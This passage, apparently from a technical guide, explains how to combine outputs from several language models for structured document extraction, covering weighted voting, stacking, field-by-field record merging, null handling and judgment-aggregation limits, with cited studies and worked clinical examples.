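With enough samples, a vote returns the answer the model is most likely to give. If a letter offers two possible values for a field, Condorcet's theorem implies that a vote of nine samples is right 90% of the time when a single sample is right 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time when a single sample is right 30% of the time. Repeated sampling therefore corrects occasional slips, but it makes errors more frequent on letters the model usually misreads.

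For a short value written without any reasoning, a single answer at temperature 0 is usually already the model's most likely answer, so voting over several samples (self-consistency) adds little. If the model writes out its reasoning first, many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the single most likely line may lead to a different one. Self-consistency should therefore help more with fields the model has to work out, such as a total daily dose, than with a date it only has to copy.

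Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same mistake. They asked models from the Qwen and Llama families trivia and science questions, and drew 15 more samples for every question a model got wrong. If all 15 repeated the wrong answer, they called the error *self-consistent*. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or more common.

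A second model often avoids the first model's self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure understates the overlap that matters for a vote, since it leaves out questions that Llama got wrong in a different way or only some of the time. Llama was also the larger model.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most samples failed, from 37%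 to 14% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In a wider comparison of eight models on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 for those that did not. In both groups, the gain was about a quarter of the possible improvement.

### Mixed models against repeated sampling

If models make different stable mistakes, mixing models should work better than sampling one model repeatedly. Early results with *mixture-of-agents* seemed to confirm this. In this method, several models each write an answer, and another model, the aggregator, reads them all and writes a final one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

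*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit of Mixture-of-Agents came from mixing different models. The researchers kept the aggregator but replaced the answers of six different models with six samples from the best of them. The mixture scored 59.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the repeated samples scored 65.7%. The six models' individual scores varied widely, from 25.4% to 53.1%.

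They then took three small models, each the best of the three at one subject, and tried 13 mixtures of six answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU (many subjects) | CRUX (predicting what code does) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six samples of the best model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

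On code and mathematics, every mixture was less accurate than a single answer from the best model. On mathematics, even merging that model's own samples reduced accuracy, probably because the aggregator was weak at the subject. A plain vote avoids this problem because no model has to judge the answers.

Li and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Across about 70 sets of answers in each subject, the merged answer was more accurate when the members were more accurate and when their answers were more varied. But an increase of one standard deviation in the members' accuracy was associated with a gain 1.4 to 3.2 times as large as the same increase in variety.

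When the questions came from all three subjects, two mixtures beat repeated samples of the best overall model, but only by 0.2 and 0.4 points. Using the best model for each subject beat both mixtures by nearly 3 points, but this requires knowing the subject of every question. In extraction, the field being filled is always known, so the software can use the best model for each field.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested plain votes with newer models. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models by nine providers and compared each group's vote with its best member. On average, the vote was less accurate than the best member by 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on easy ones.

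In a second experiment, Chen compared the combined answers of six models, whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5%, with repeated samples of the best one. With three answers on each side, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it did better in all 60 ways of dividing the samples that Chen tried. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points, which is within noise.

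The results of the two experiments are compatible because the experiments used different members and baselines. In the first, many of the 455 groups combined a strong model with weaker ones that could outvote it, and the baseline was the strong model alone. In the second, the members were closer in accuracy, and the baseline was repeated sampling. The error correlation was 0.80 for repeated samples and 0.42 for different models, so three repeated samples counted as about 1.15 effective votes, while answers from three different models counted as about 1.63.

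A simple calculation gives an advantage of about the same size. Suppose every member is right on 80% of yes-or-no fields, and the chance of a correct answer varies with a field's difficulty according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). A vote of three is then right 80.2% of the time if the correlation between members' errors is 0.80, and 82.3% if it is 0.42. Mixing equally good models gains about two points in this example, and a modest gap in accuracy between the models would cancel that gain.

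### Members of unequal accuracy

The size of gap that a vote can tolerate follows from a short argument. On a yes-or-no field, a vote of three differs from its best member's answer only when the other two both disagree with that member. Therefore

accuracy of the vote − accuracy of the best member = P(best wrong, other two right) − P(best right, other two wrong)

Suppose three members make independent errors and are right on 95%, 80% and 80% of fields. A majority vote corrects the best member on 0.05 × 0.8² = 3.2% of fields and wrongly overrules it on 0.95 × 0.2² = 3.8%, so the vote's accuracy is 94.4%, slightly below the best member's. If the two weaker members are each right on 85% of fields, the vote corrects the best member on 3.6% and wrongly overrules it on 2.1%, so its accuracy is 96.5%.

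A model's *odds* of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability of being right, so a model that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. Adding two independent partners that are as accurate as each other improves on the best member alone if the square of each partner's odds is greater than the best member's odds.

| Accuracy of the best member | Accuracy each partner must exceed |
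|---|---|
| 90% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 81.3% |
| 98% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 90.9% |

These thresholds are too low for partners that share errors. If the members are still 95%, 85% and 85% accurate, but the two partners' errors have a correlation of 0.42, the figure Chen measured between models, both partners are wrong on 7.6% of fields instead of 2.3%. Even if their errors remain independent of the best member's, the vote's accuracy falls from 96.5% to 91.7%, which is worse than using the best member alone.

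Voting can bring little gain when the members are unequal, as a trial outside structured extraction shows. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined three models that correct learners' English. On one dataset, the models scored 0.660, 0.642 and 0.493 on the main measure, where 1 is perfect. Four ways of voting scored between 0.625 and 0.662, and none was significantly better than the best model.

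### Log-odds weights

Instead of excluding weaker models, we can give their votes less weight. Suppose the answers "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the models err independently, and model i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, each vote for "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and each vote for "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

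log odds of "yes" = sum of wᵢ over "yes" votes − sum of wᵢ over "no" votes

where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The answer with the larger total weight is the more probable one. A model that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one at 85% gets 1.73 and one at 80% gets 1.39. Two models at 80% have a combined weight of 2.77, which is less than 2.94, so the weighted vote always follows the best model and is 95% accurate. Two at 85% have a combined weight of 3.47, so they outvote the best model when they agree. The weighted vote then gives the same result as the plain one, with 96.5% accuracy. The direct calculation also supports counting the weaker pair's votes at 85% but not at 80%.

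Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend these weights to fields with K possible answers:

wᵢ = ln((K − 1)pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The weighted vote is provably at least as accurate as any other way of combining the same answers if the models err independently and each wrong answer is equally likely. It is more accurate than its best member unless that member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. If the models are equally accurate, their weights are equal, so a plain vote is already the best rule.

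The number of possible answers can change which answer wins. With four possible answers, the weights for models with 95% and 80% accuracy are 4.04 and 2.48, so two models at 80% can now outvote one at 95%. This is reasonable if wrong answers are spread evenly over the possible values, because two independent models would then seldom make the same mistake. Extraction errors often concentrate on one or two misleading values in the document, so setting K to the number of categories in the schema would give weaker models too much influence.

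The weights also require an estimate of each model's accuracy, and an estimate from a small sample can easily mislead. Suppose two models each get a yes-or-no field right on 25 of 30 scored letters, for a combined weight of 3.22. If a third model gets 28 right, its weight is 2.64 and the other two can outvote it. With one more letter right, its weight would be 3.37, and the software would always use its answer. If it got all 30 right, the formula would give it an infinite weight, so people usually add a small constant to the counts of right and wrong answers.

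Weighting votes by a model's own confidence avoids the need to measure its accuracy, but has shown little benefit in tests on repeated samples. Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM answer by its probability, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tried seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases.

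### Selecting members with scored examples

When models err independently, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. Turkmen and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions and propose a selection method for models with correlated errors. It uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the truth. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a model that is right 95% of the time provides 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, and a model at 80% provides 0.28. The method has four steps:

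1. Run every candidate on questions with known answers and record what each one says.
2. Choose the model whose answers provide the most information alone.
3. For each remaining model, calculate how much information it adds to the answers of the models already chosen, and add the one that contributes most.
4. Repeat the third step until the group reaches the size the budget allows.

The method is *greedy*, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones, so it may miss the best group overall. To combine the chosen models' answers, the software looks up how often "yes" was correct in the scored examples where the models gave the same pattern of answers.

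Calculating the added information directly avoids a flaw in simpler diversity rules that only penalise agreement. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so such rules tend to favour weak models. On a set of medical exam questions, one such rule first chose a model with 83.1% accuracy, then two with 66.0% and 66.8%. Turkmen and colleagues' method chose the same first model, then two with 82.2% and 77.4%.

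The greedy method reduced error only slightly. On the medical questions, the five models it chose had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9%, so combining the five most accurate models did no better than using the best one alone. On MMLU, the greedy method's error rate was 14.4% with four models and 14.1% with six, compared with 15.0% and 14.9% for the four and six most accurate models.

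Turkmen and colleagues had much more scored data than most extraction projects do. They turned each exam question into two true-or-false statements and used 80% of the statements to estimate the information and fill the lookup table. That gave them about 6,700 scored statements for the medical questions and 8,000 for MMLU. Even this was too little for large groups, because k models can give 2ᵏ patterns of answers. With all 13 models on MMLU, there were 8,192 possible patterns, more than the number of scored statements, and the error rose to 17.1%.

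### Selecting members without scored examples

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, choose members without using any correct answers. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and compared their responses with a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two responses share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. For responses x and y, with C standing for compressed size, the distance is

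(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Response length and letter frequencies also affect this distance. To remove their influence, the researchers scrambled the characters in every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the new distances did not predict. They interpret the remainder as a sign of how differently two models produce text.

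They then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five by how distinct the members were and compared the 200 most diverse groups with random groups of similar capability. When at least three of the five members had to agree, the diverse groups gave 72.4 correct and 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the random groups gave 71.6 correct and 12.7 wrong. The remaining questions had no majority. The table shows the change on each benchmark.

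| Benchmark | Change in correct answers per 100 | Change in wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.74 | −0.18 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | +0.86 | −0.86 |
| WorldSense (simple reasoning) | +1.26 | −1.42 |
| BBEH-mini (hard reasoning) | +1.64 | −0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | +0.14 | −0.32 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | +1.54 | −1.97 |
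| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | +2.60 | −2.03 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −1.20 | −4.32 |
| AGIEval (entrance and professional exams) | +0.57 | −0.58 |
| Mean | +0.84 | −1.26 |

Wrong answers fell on all ten benchmarks, but about a third of the total reduction came from Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups reached a majority less often and so gave fewer correct and fewer wrong answers. Without that benchmark, the mean reduction is 0.92 wrong answers per 100.

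Voting among members chosen for diversity was less accurate than the best member alone. In the diverse groups, the average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, a majority vote 72.4% and a plurality vote 78.1%. The best member, which Tieman and Markou identified on separate questions, answered 84.7% correctly. Choosing for diversity is therefore useful mainly to someone who has decided to use a vote and cannot tell which model is best. Because it does not measure accuracy, it can put weak models in the group unless the user first screens them out.

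### Learning the weights

Four ways to set weights differ in how much scored data they need and how they handle shared errors. Suppose Models A and C always give the same answer to a yes-or-no field and are right on 80% of letters, while Model B errs independently of them and is right on 90%. A plain vote always returns A and C's answer. The table shows the results of the other methods when they have enough documents.

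| Method | Scored documents needed | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | None | 80% |
| Log-odds weights | Enough to measure each model's accuracy | 80% |
| Dawid and Skene's algorithm | None, but many unscored ones | 80% |
| Weights from agreement between models | None, but many unscored ones | 80% |
| Stacking | Enough to learn who is right when models disagree | 90% |

Log-odds weights fail here even when they are calculated from the true accuracies. A and C each have a weight of 1.39 and B has 2.20, so A and C together outweigh B. The formula counts their shared answer as two independent pieces of evidence when it is only one.

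Dawid and Skene devised their algorithm in 1979 to combine several clinicians' assessments of the same patients when nobody knew the correct ones. Applied to extraction, it starts by treating the vote on each document as a first guess at the truth, and from this it estimates how often each member gives each answer for each true category. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of every possible answer for every document, and repeats the last two steps until the results barely change. The estimates can capture habits that a single accuracy figure would hide, such as often writing "no" when the correct value is "not documented".

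The algorithm assumes that members err independently once the true answer is fixed. In the example, A and C form a majority on every letter, so the algorithm estimates their accuracy at 100%. B agrees with them on 74% of letters, so its estimated accuracy is 74%. B therefore gets the lowest weight, although it is the most accurate model. Adding more unscored letters reduces the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them.

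Ai and colleagues estimate accuracies from how often models agree. The idea is easiest to see for a yes-or-no field. Two independent models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Rearranging this gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three models provide three such equations, which is enough to solve for their accuracies if each model is better than chance. For example, suppose three independent models are right 95%, 80% and 80% of the time. The first agrees with each of the others on 77% of fields, and the other two agree with each other on 68%. Calculating 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair gives 0.54, 0.54 and 0.36. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives 0.81, whose square root is 0.9. This equals 2 × accuracy − 1 for the first model, so its accuracy is 95%. With more models or more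 possible answers, the researchers find the accuracies that best fit all the observed patterns, then use them in the log-odds formula.

For Models A, B and C, these equations give accuracies of 100%, 74% and 100%, the same wrong result as Dawid and Skene's algorithm. Agreement alone cannot distinguish two excellent models from two that make the same mistakes.

Real models are rarely so closely tied, and the method improved on plain voting in tests with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama3.1-8B and Phi-4.

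| Task | Plain vote | Weights from agreement | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which answer people prefer) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat the best model on two tasks, by about half a point on each, but not on MMLU. Ai and colleagues object to the comparison with the best model because a user without the correct answers could not tell which model is best. Shared mistakes remained a serious problem. On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to only 24.8%.

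*Stacking* trains a second, usually much smaller, model on the members' outputs. For extraction, each candidate value in a scored document can be a training example. The inputs record which members returned the value and which field it belongs to, and the target is whether the value was correct. For a new document, the software returns the candidate with the highest predicted chance of being correct. Kogan and colleagues used a simple form of stacking when they fitted weights for BERT and PaLM 2-L on 100 passages, and Turkmen and colleagues' lookup table is a more flexible form.

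Stacking does not have to assume that the models' errors are independent. In the example, B disagrees with A and C on 26% of letters and is right on 69% of those, so a stacked model with enough data learns to follow B and reaches 90% accuracy. But a sample of thirty scored letters would contain only about eight such disagreements, and B would have the better record on them in about four out of five samples of that size.

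Stacking cannot supply the right value when every member returns the same wrong one. It can also fail when documents change. If a hospital adopts a new letter template that causes B to make errors, the learned weights will still favour B until someone scores new letters. Users who tuned their prompts on the scored letters should fit the weights on different letters, because the tuning may have made some members look more accurate than they are.

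### How many members to use

Voting between two models cannot improve on both, so three is the practical minimum. When errors are correlated, the gain from adding more models shrinks quickly. In the earlier calculation, with members that are each 80% accurate and a correlation of 0.42, a vote of three is right 82.3% of the time, a vote of five 83.1% and a vote of nine 83.7%. With repeated samples at a correlation of 0.80, a vote of nine is right only 80.3% of the time.

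These figures assume that every added member is as good as the first, but most users begin with their best models and have only weaker ones left to add. When Ai and colleagues added a weaker model from each of the same four families, accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.4% to between 88.5% and 88.6%, depending on how they estimated the weights. Li and colleagues added a second model after merging 30 samples from the first. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was as accurate as the first, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was 5% worse. Adding more samples from the same model sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

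When two models are added to an odd-sized vote on a yes-or-no field, they can change the result only if the margin was one vote and both new models vote against the winning answer. Their accuracy over all documents is therefore a poor guide to their value, since narrow votes tend to occur on the harder fields. Going from three models to five also adds two queries per document, which is worthwhile only if scored documents show that the new pair is right more often than wrong when it overturns the original three.

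## Merging whole records field by field

Voting and averaging work only when equivalent answers are written the same way, which is seldom true of whole records. One model may write "1.7 cm" where another writes "17 mm", and two models' drug lists may have different numbers of rows. The software first has to make the values comparable and work out which rows correspond.

*A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* (Fiscus, 1997) addressed this problem in speech recognition. It describes ROVER, a program that combines transcripts from several speech recognisers. Transcripts of the same speech differ in length because recognisers miss some words and insert others. ROVER aligns the transcripts so that corresponding words share a slot, puts an empty marker wherever a transcript has no word, and then votes on each slot separately. With five recognisers, a plain vote reduced the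 word error rate from the best recogniser's 44.9% to 39.7%. The gain was possible because the recognisers made different mistakes. Of 5,919 stretches of speech containing errors, the best recogniser alone made errors in 738 and the second best alone in 755.

ROVER aligns outputs using only the words and their order. Records are easier to align because the schema names every field, so only the rows inside lists need matching.

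### From three outputs to one record

Suppose the three records for the breast clinic letter first arrive in the forms below. The last column gives the result of merging them.

| Field | Model A | Model B | Model C | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Invasive ductal carcinoma | IDC | invasive lobular carcinoma | invasive ductal carcinoma |
| Invasive tumour size (mm) | 22 mm | 17 | 2.2 cm | 22 |
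| Date of surgery | 2025-03-03 | 14 March 2025 | 03/03/2025 | 3 March 2025 |
| Current drugs | Femara, amlodipine, metformin | letrozole, amlodipine | letrozole, ramipril, amlodipine, metformin | letrozole, amlodipine, metformin |
| Smoking status | (field missing) | never smoked | not stated | null |

No two models' values match on any field as written. The software first checks that it can read each record and that every value has the type the schema requires. It can repair "22 mm", which is text where the schema requires a number. It should rerun a model whose output breaks off halfway, because the missing fields would otherwise look like nulls.

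Next it *normalises* the values by rewriting equivalent answers in one standard form. It puts all dates in one format and all sizes in one unit. A table of synonyms turns "IDC" into "invasive ductal carcinoma" and the brand name Femara into letrozole. Two models now agree on the diagnosis, two on the size and two on the date.

Normalisation can also introduce errors. The date 03/04/2025 means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States, so the software needs to know where the letter came from. An overly broad synonym table can erase important distinctions, such as that between "adenocarcinoma" and "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma". LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, recognises eight common date formats but leaves some strings unchanged, including any made up only of digits and any that would give a year outside 1900 to 2100. Without such limits, normalisation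 could turn an account number into a date.

After aligning the rows of any lists, the software combines each field according to its type. It takes the most common value for categories, dates and copied numbers, and the mean or median for judgments on a scale. For lists, it holds a separate vote on each item. In the example, letrozole and amlodipine each have three votes, metformin has two and ramipril has one. Keeping the drugs that at least two models returned gives the correct list, whereas voting on whole lists produced a three-way tie.

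Finally, the software validates the merged record and checks any rules that link its fields. For example, the date of surgery should not be later than the date of the letter, and the lines of an invoice should add up to its total. The merged record passes these checks even though one of its five fields, the tumour size, is wrong. Neither a range check nor a search of the text would catch the error, because 22 mm is a plausible size and appears in the letter.

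### Matching rows by key

Suppose the schema gives each drug its own row. If the software matches rows by their position in the list, Model C's extra drug shifts its later rows, so they line up with the wrong rows from the other models.

| Position | Model A | Model B | Model C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | letrozole | letrozole | letrozole | letrozole |
| 2 | amlodipine | amlodipine | ramipril | amlodipine |
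| 3 | metformin | (no row) | amlodipine | tie |
| 4 | (no row) | (no row) | metformin | (no row) |

If rows are matched by position, two models can both find metformin but list it in different rows, so their votes for it aren't counted together. Matching rows by drug name combines those votes. On a long list, a single row missing near the top shifts every row below it. Misalignment can do more damage when rows have several columns, because voting on each column separately can attach one drug's dose to another drug's name.

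Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues ran several extraction systems on each document and compared the outputs to get reliable reference values for their benchmark. They matched rows by an *identity key*, never by position. An identity key is a field that the schema declares to identify the row, such as a claim number or a vehicle identification number.

A key helps only if the models extract it correctly. If one model gets a digit of a claim number wrong, its row matches nothing, so the real claim loses a vote and a spurious claim appears. Some keys need more than one field. If a patient takes the same drug at two strengths, matching on the drug name alone would merge two prescriptions into one.

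For lists without a natural key, the software can pair rows by how much of their content agrees. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing of two lists that leaves the fewest mismatched cells overall. ExtractBench uses it to score a system's output against the reference. The algorithm pairs only two lists at a time, so to merge three or more, the software must start with one list and add the others in turn. ROVER merges transcripts the same way, and Fiscus notes that the order of merging somewhat affects the result.

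### When most models return null

A model can leave a field out of its output instead of writing null. In the example, Model A omits smoking status, Model B returns "never smoked" and Model C returns "not stated", which counts as null. If the software treats the omission as an abstention, the vote is tied one to one. If it treats the omission as a vote for null, null wins two to one. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues chose the second rule when labelling scanned forms, with up to five systems voting on every field.

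They sorted the votes into four groups: unanimous, majority, split and all null. They sent split votes to an adjudicator, along with any field where most systems returned null but a minority found a value, because they thought the ensemble should catch fields that a system silently drops.

A null is weaker evidence than a value because it can arise in more ways. The document may not contain the value, or the model may have missed the passage or stopped before reaching it. Stopping early is common in long documents. On ExtractBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty, and the commercial models often cut long lists short. If two of three models stop before reaching a value, a majority vote will return null even when the third model found it.

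A two-to-one majority for null can be unreliable. As a rough example, suppose half of all letters mention smoking. Each of three models returns a value for 80% of the letters that mention it and 5% of those that don't, and the models err independently. Exactly one model then returns a value on 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% of the letters that mention smoking and on 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² = 13.5% of those that don't. When the vote is two nulls to one value, the letter mentions smoking 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% when all three models return null.

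The 41% depends heavily on the field. If only one letter in ten mentioned smoking, the figure would fall to 7%, and reviewing every lone value would mostly waste time. It also depends on the models' typical errors. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, so a lone value there is more likely to be false. In the example letter, a reviewer would find no support for "never smoked" and leave the null in place.

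ROVER needs a substitute confidence score for empty slots, because its more elaborate voting schemes use each recogniser's confidence in its words and a missing word has no score. Fiscus tried a range of substitute scores on transcripts with known errors and kept the one that gave the fewest errors. Someone with enough scored documents could set a separate null weight for each field in the same way.

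### How many models must find an item

Voting on a list item by item requires a threshold, the minimum number of models that must return an item for the merged list to include it. Suppose each of three independent models finds a true item 80% of the time and invents a given false one 10% of the time.

| Keep items returned by | True item kept | False item kept |
|---|---|---|
| One model used alone | 80% | 10% |
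| At least one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

A threshold of two improves on a single model in both columns. Raising or lowering it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For a letter with five true drugs and five plausible false ones, such as drugs the patient has stopped, precision would be about 79% at a threshold of one, 97% at two and 99.8% at three.

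The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a letter contains equal numbers of true and tempting false items, an item that exactly one model returns is true 28% of the time. Keeping it is worthwhile only if missing a true item is more than about two and a half times as bad as adding a false one, which might be the case in a safety check for drug allergies. No threshold removes an error that every model makes, such as listing ramipril because they all miss the word "stopped".

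Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*, tested several thresholds. Their team at IBM built a tool that lists the parts of a machine that are likely to fail. Since two models may name the same part differently, the method groups names by meaning before counting them:

1. Within each model's list, group names that mean the same thing and keep one from each group, so that no list can vote twice for a part.
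2. Pool the remaining names from all the lists and group them again.
3. Keep every group with at least the required number of names, and output one name from each.

The software judges whether two names mean the same thing by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how similar the lists are. A name joins a group only if its similarity to every name already there is at least 0.95. This stops a chain of near-synonyms from bringing names for two different parts into the same group.

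The table compares merged lists with the best score that any single setup reached on each measure.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single result on each measure | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.587 |
| Five lists, part in at least one | 0.669 | 0.457 | 0.543 |
| Five lists, part in at least two | 0.610 | 0.584 | 0.597 |
| Three lists, part in at least two | 0.558 | 0.658 | 0.604 |
| Three lists, part in all three | 0.365 | 0.877 | 0.515 |
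| Five lists, part in all five | 0.309 | 0.910 | 0.461 |

Changing the threshold shifted recall and precision substantially in the expected directions, but the best F1 rose by only 0.017. Little of that gain came from mixing models. The five lists came from two models, Llama 3 and Flan-UL2, prompted with their worked examples in different orders. Three lists from Llama 3 alone, with a threshold of two, reached an F1 of 0.600.

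The models in this test listed a machine's parts given only its name. A model extracting from a letter has the answer in its input, so its recall should be higher, and its false items are more likely to be things the letter mentions.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications*, applied a similar vote to real technical standards for 5G networks. Five models extracted rules that each give a starting state, a condition, an action and the state that follows. Rules from two models counted as the same if both states matched exactly and the quoted passages for the condition and the action each overlapped by at least 75% of the shorter passage. On one standard, the majority vote had a precision of 91.9% and a recall of 90.4%, while the best single model, GPT-4o, had a precision of 79.1% and a recall of 92.6%. Voting removed many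 false rules but also a few true ones. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed obvious inconsistencies by hand before voting and chose the 75% threshold based on results from the same evaluation.

The similarity threshold affects which items reach the count threshold. If it is too strict, two names for one part stay in separate groups and neither gets enough votes, and if it is too loose, different items merge. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) describes a tool that merges themes from repeated readings of interviews, grouping themes whose similarity is above 0.70 and keeping those found in at least half of the runs. Such a loose setting may suit themes, which every run words differently, but it would be dangerous for drugs, since two drugs with related uses can have similar representations. A lookup table of names is safer for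 drugs.

A threshold can also produce an empty list when every model returned at least one item. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) give the example of asking which oceans border the United States and getting three answers that each name a different ocean, the Pacific, the Atlantic and the Indian. No ocean appears in half of the answers, so the merged list is empty. They regard this as a useful way for a model to abstain when it is uncertain. In an extracted record, though, an empty list usually means that the document contains no items, so the software should record that the models disagreed.

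### Records that contradict themselves

Voting on fields separately can produce a combination of values that no model returned. The merged record can therefore be better than any model's own record, but it can also be inconsistent. Suppose a pathology schema asks whether there is invasion, whether lymph nodes are involved, and whether both are true. If one model answers yes to all three, another finds only invasion, and a third finds only lymph node involvement, the majority vote is yes, yes and no.

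| | Invasion | Nodes involved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Vote | yes | yes | no |

Merging records field by field can produce an inconsistent record even when each model's record is consistent. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant breached it. Two judges find that there was a contract and two find that there was a breach, but only one finds both, so two of the three find the defendant not liable.

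Such contradictions need at least three linked fields if every winning value has a majority and every model's own record is consistent. Any two majorities share at least one model, so some model must have returned both winning values together. Two fields can contradict each other when a value wins with less than half of the votes. With five models, the most common admission date could come from two models and the most common discharge date from two others, and the discharge date could be earlier than the admission date.

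No better voting rule can remove the problem entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a theorem by Dietrich and List about questions linked in this way. It shows that only a rule that copies one fixed member can meet all four of these conditions: it accepts any combination of consistent records, always returns a complete and consistent record, follows unanimous votes, and decides each question only from the votes on that question. Getting a consistent record from a real vote therefore requires relaxing one of the other conditions, usually by no longer deciding each field in isolation.

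### Choosing one member's record

The simplest way to guarantee consistency is to return one model's record unchanged, provided that record is consistent. Voting on whole records returns the most common one, but long records rarely match. Suppose a record has five fields, and three models each get every field right 80% of the time, independently. Voting on whole records, with ties going to a model chosen in advance, produces a fully correct record at most 40% of the time, compared with at least 58% for voting field by field.

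A less strict method picks the record that differs from the others on the fewest fields in total. In the example letter, after normalisation, Model A's record differs from B's on four fields and from C's on two, a total of six. The totals for B and C are nine and seven, so the method picks A's record, which has four correct fields. This is as good as the field-by-field vote on this letter, but the method can't return a record better than the best of its inputs.

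This is a form of *minimum Bayes risk* decoding, which chooses the output with the lowest expected distance from the outputs the model might produce. If the distance counts any difference as a complete mismatch, the best output is the most common one, which is why *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) treats self-consistency as a special case. If the distance between two lists is the number of items that appear in only one of them, Tomov and colleagues prove that the best list contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples, so it may not match any single sample.

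They compared these options on questions with several correct answers, using 20 samples from one model at a time. The table gives the average number of missing and extra items per question, so lower is better.

| Model | Most common whole list | List closest to the others | List built item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
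| Qwen3 30B | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

Building the list item by item produced 5% to 13% fewer errors than picking the closest list. The advantage in F1 was at most 0.006, perhaps because much of the gain came from leaving out doubtful items. Choosing a whole record is therefore somewhat less accurate, and it is most worthwhile when the fields depend closely on one another.

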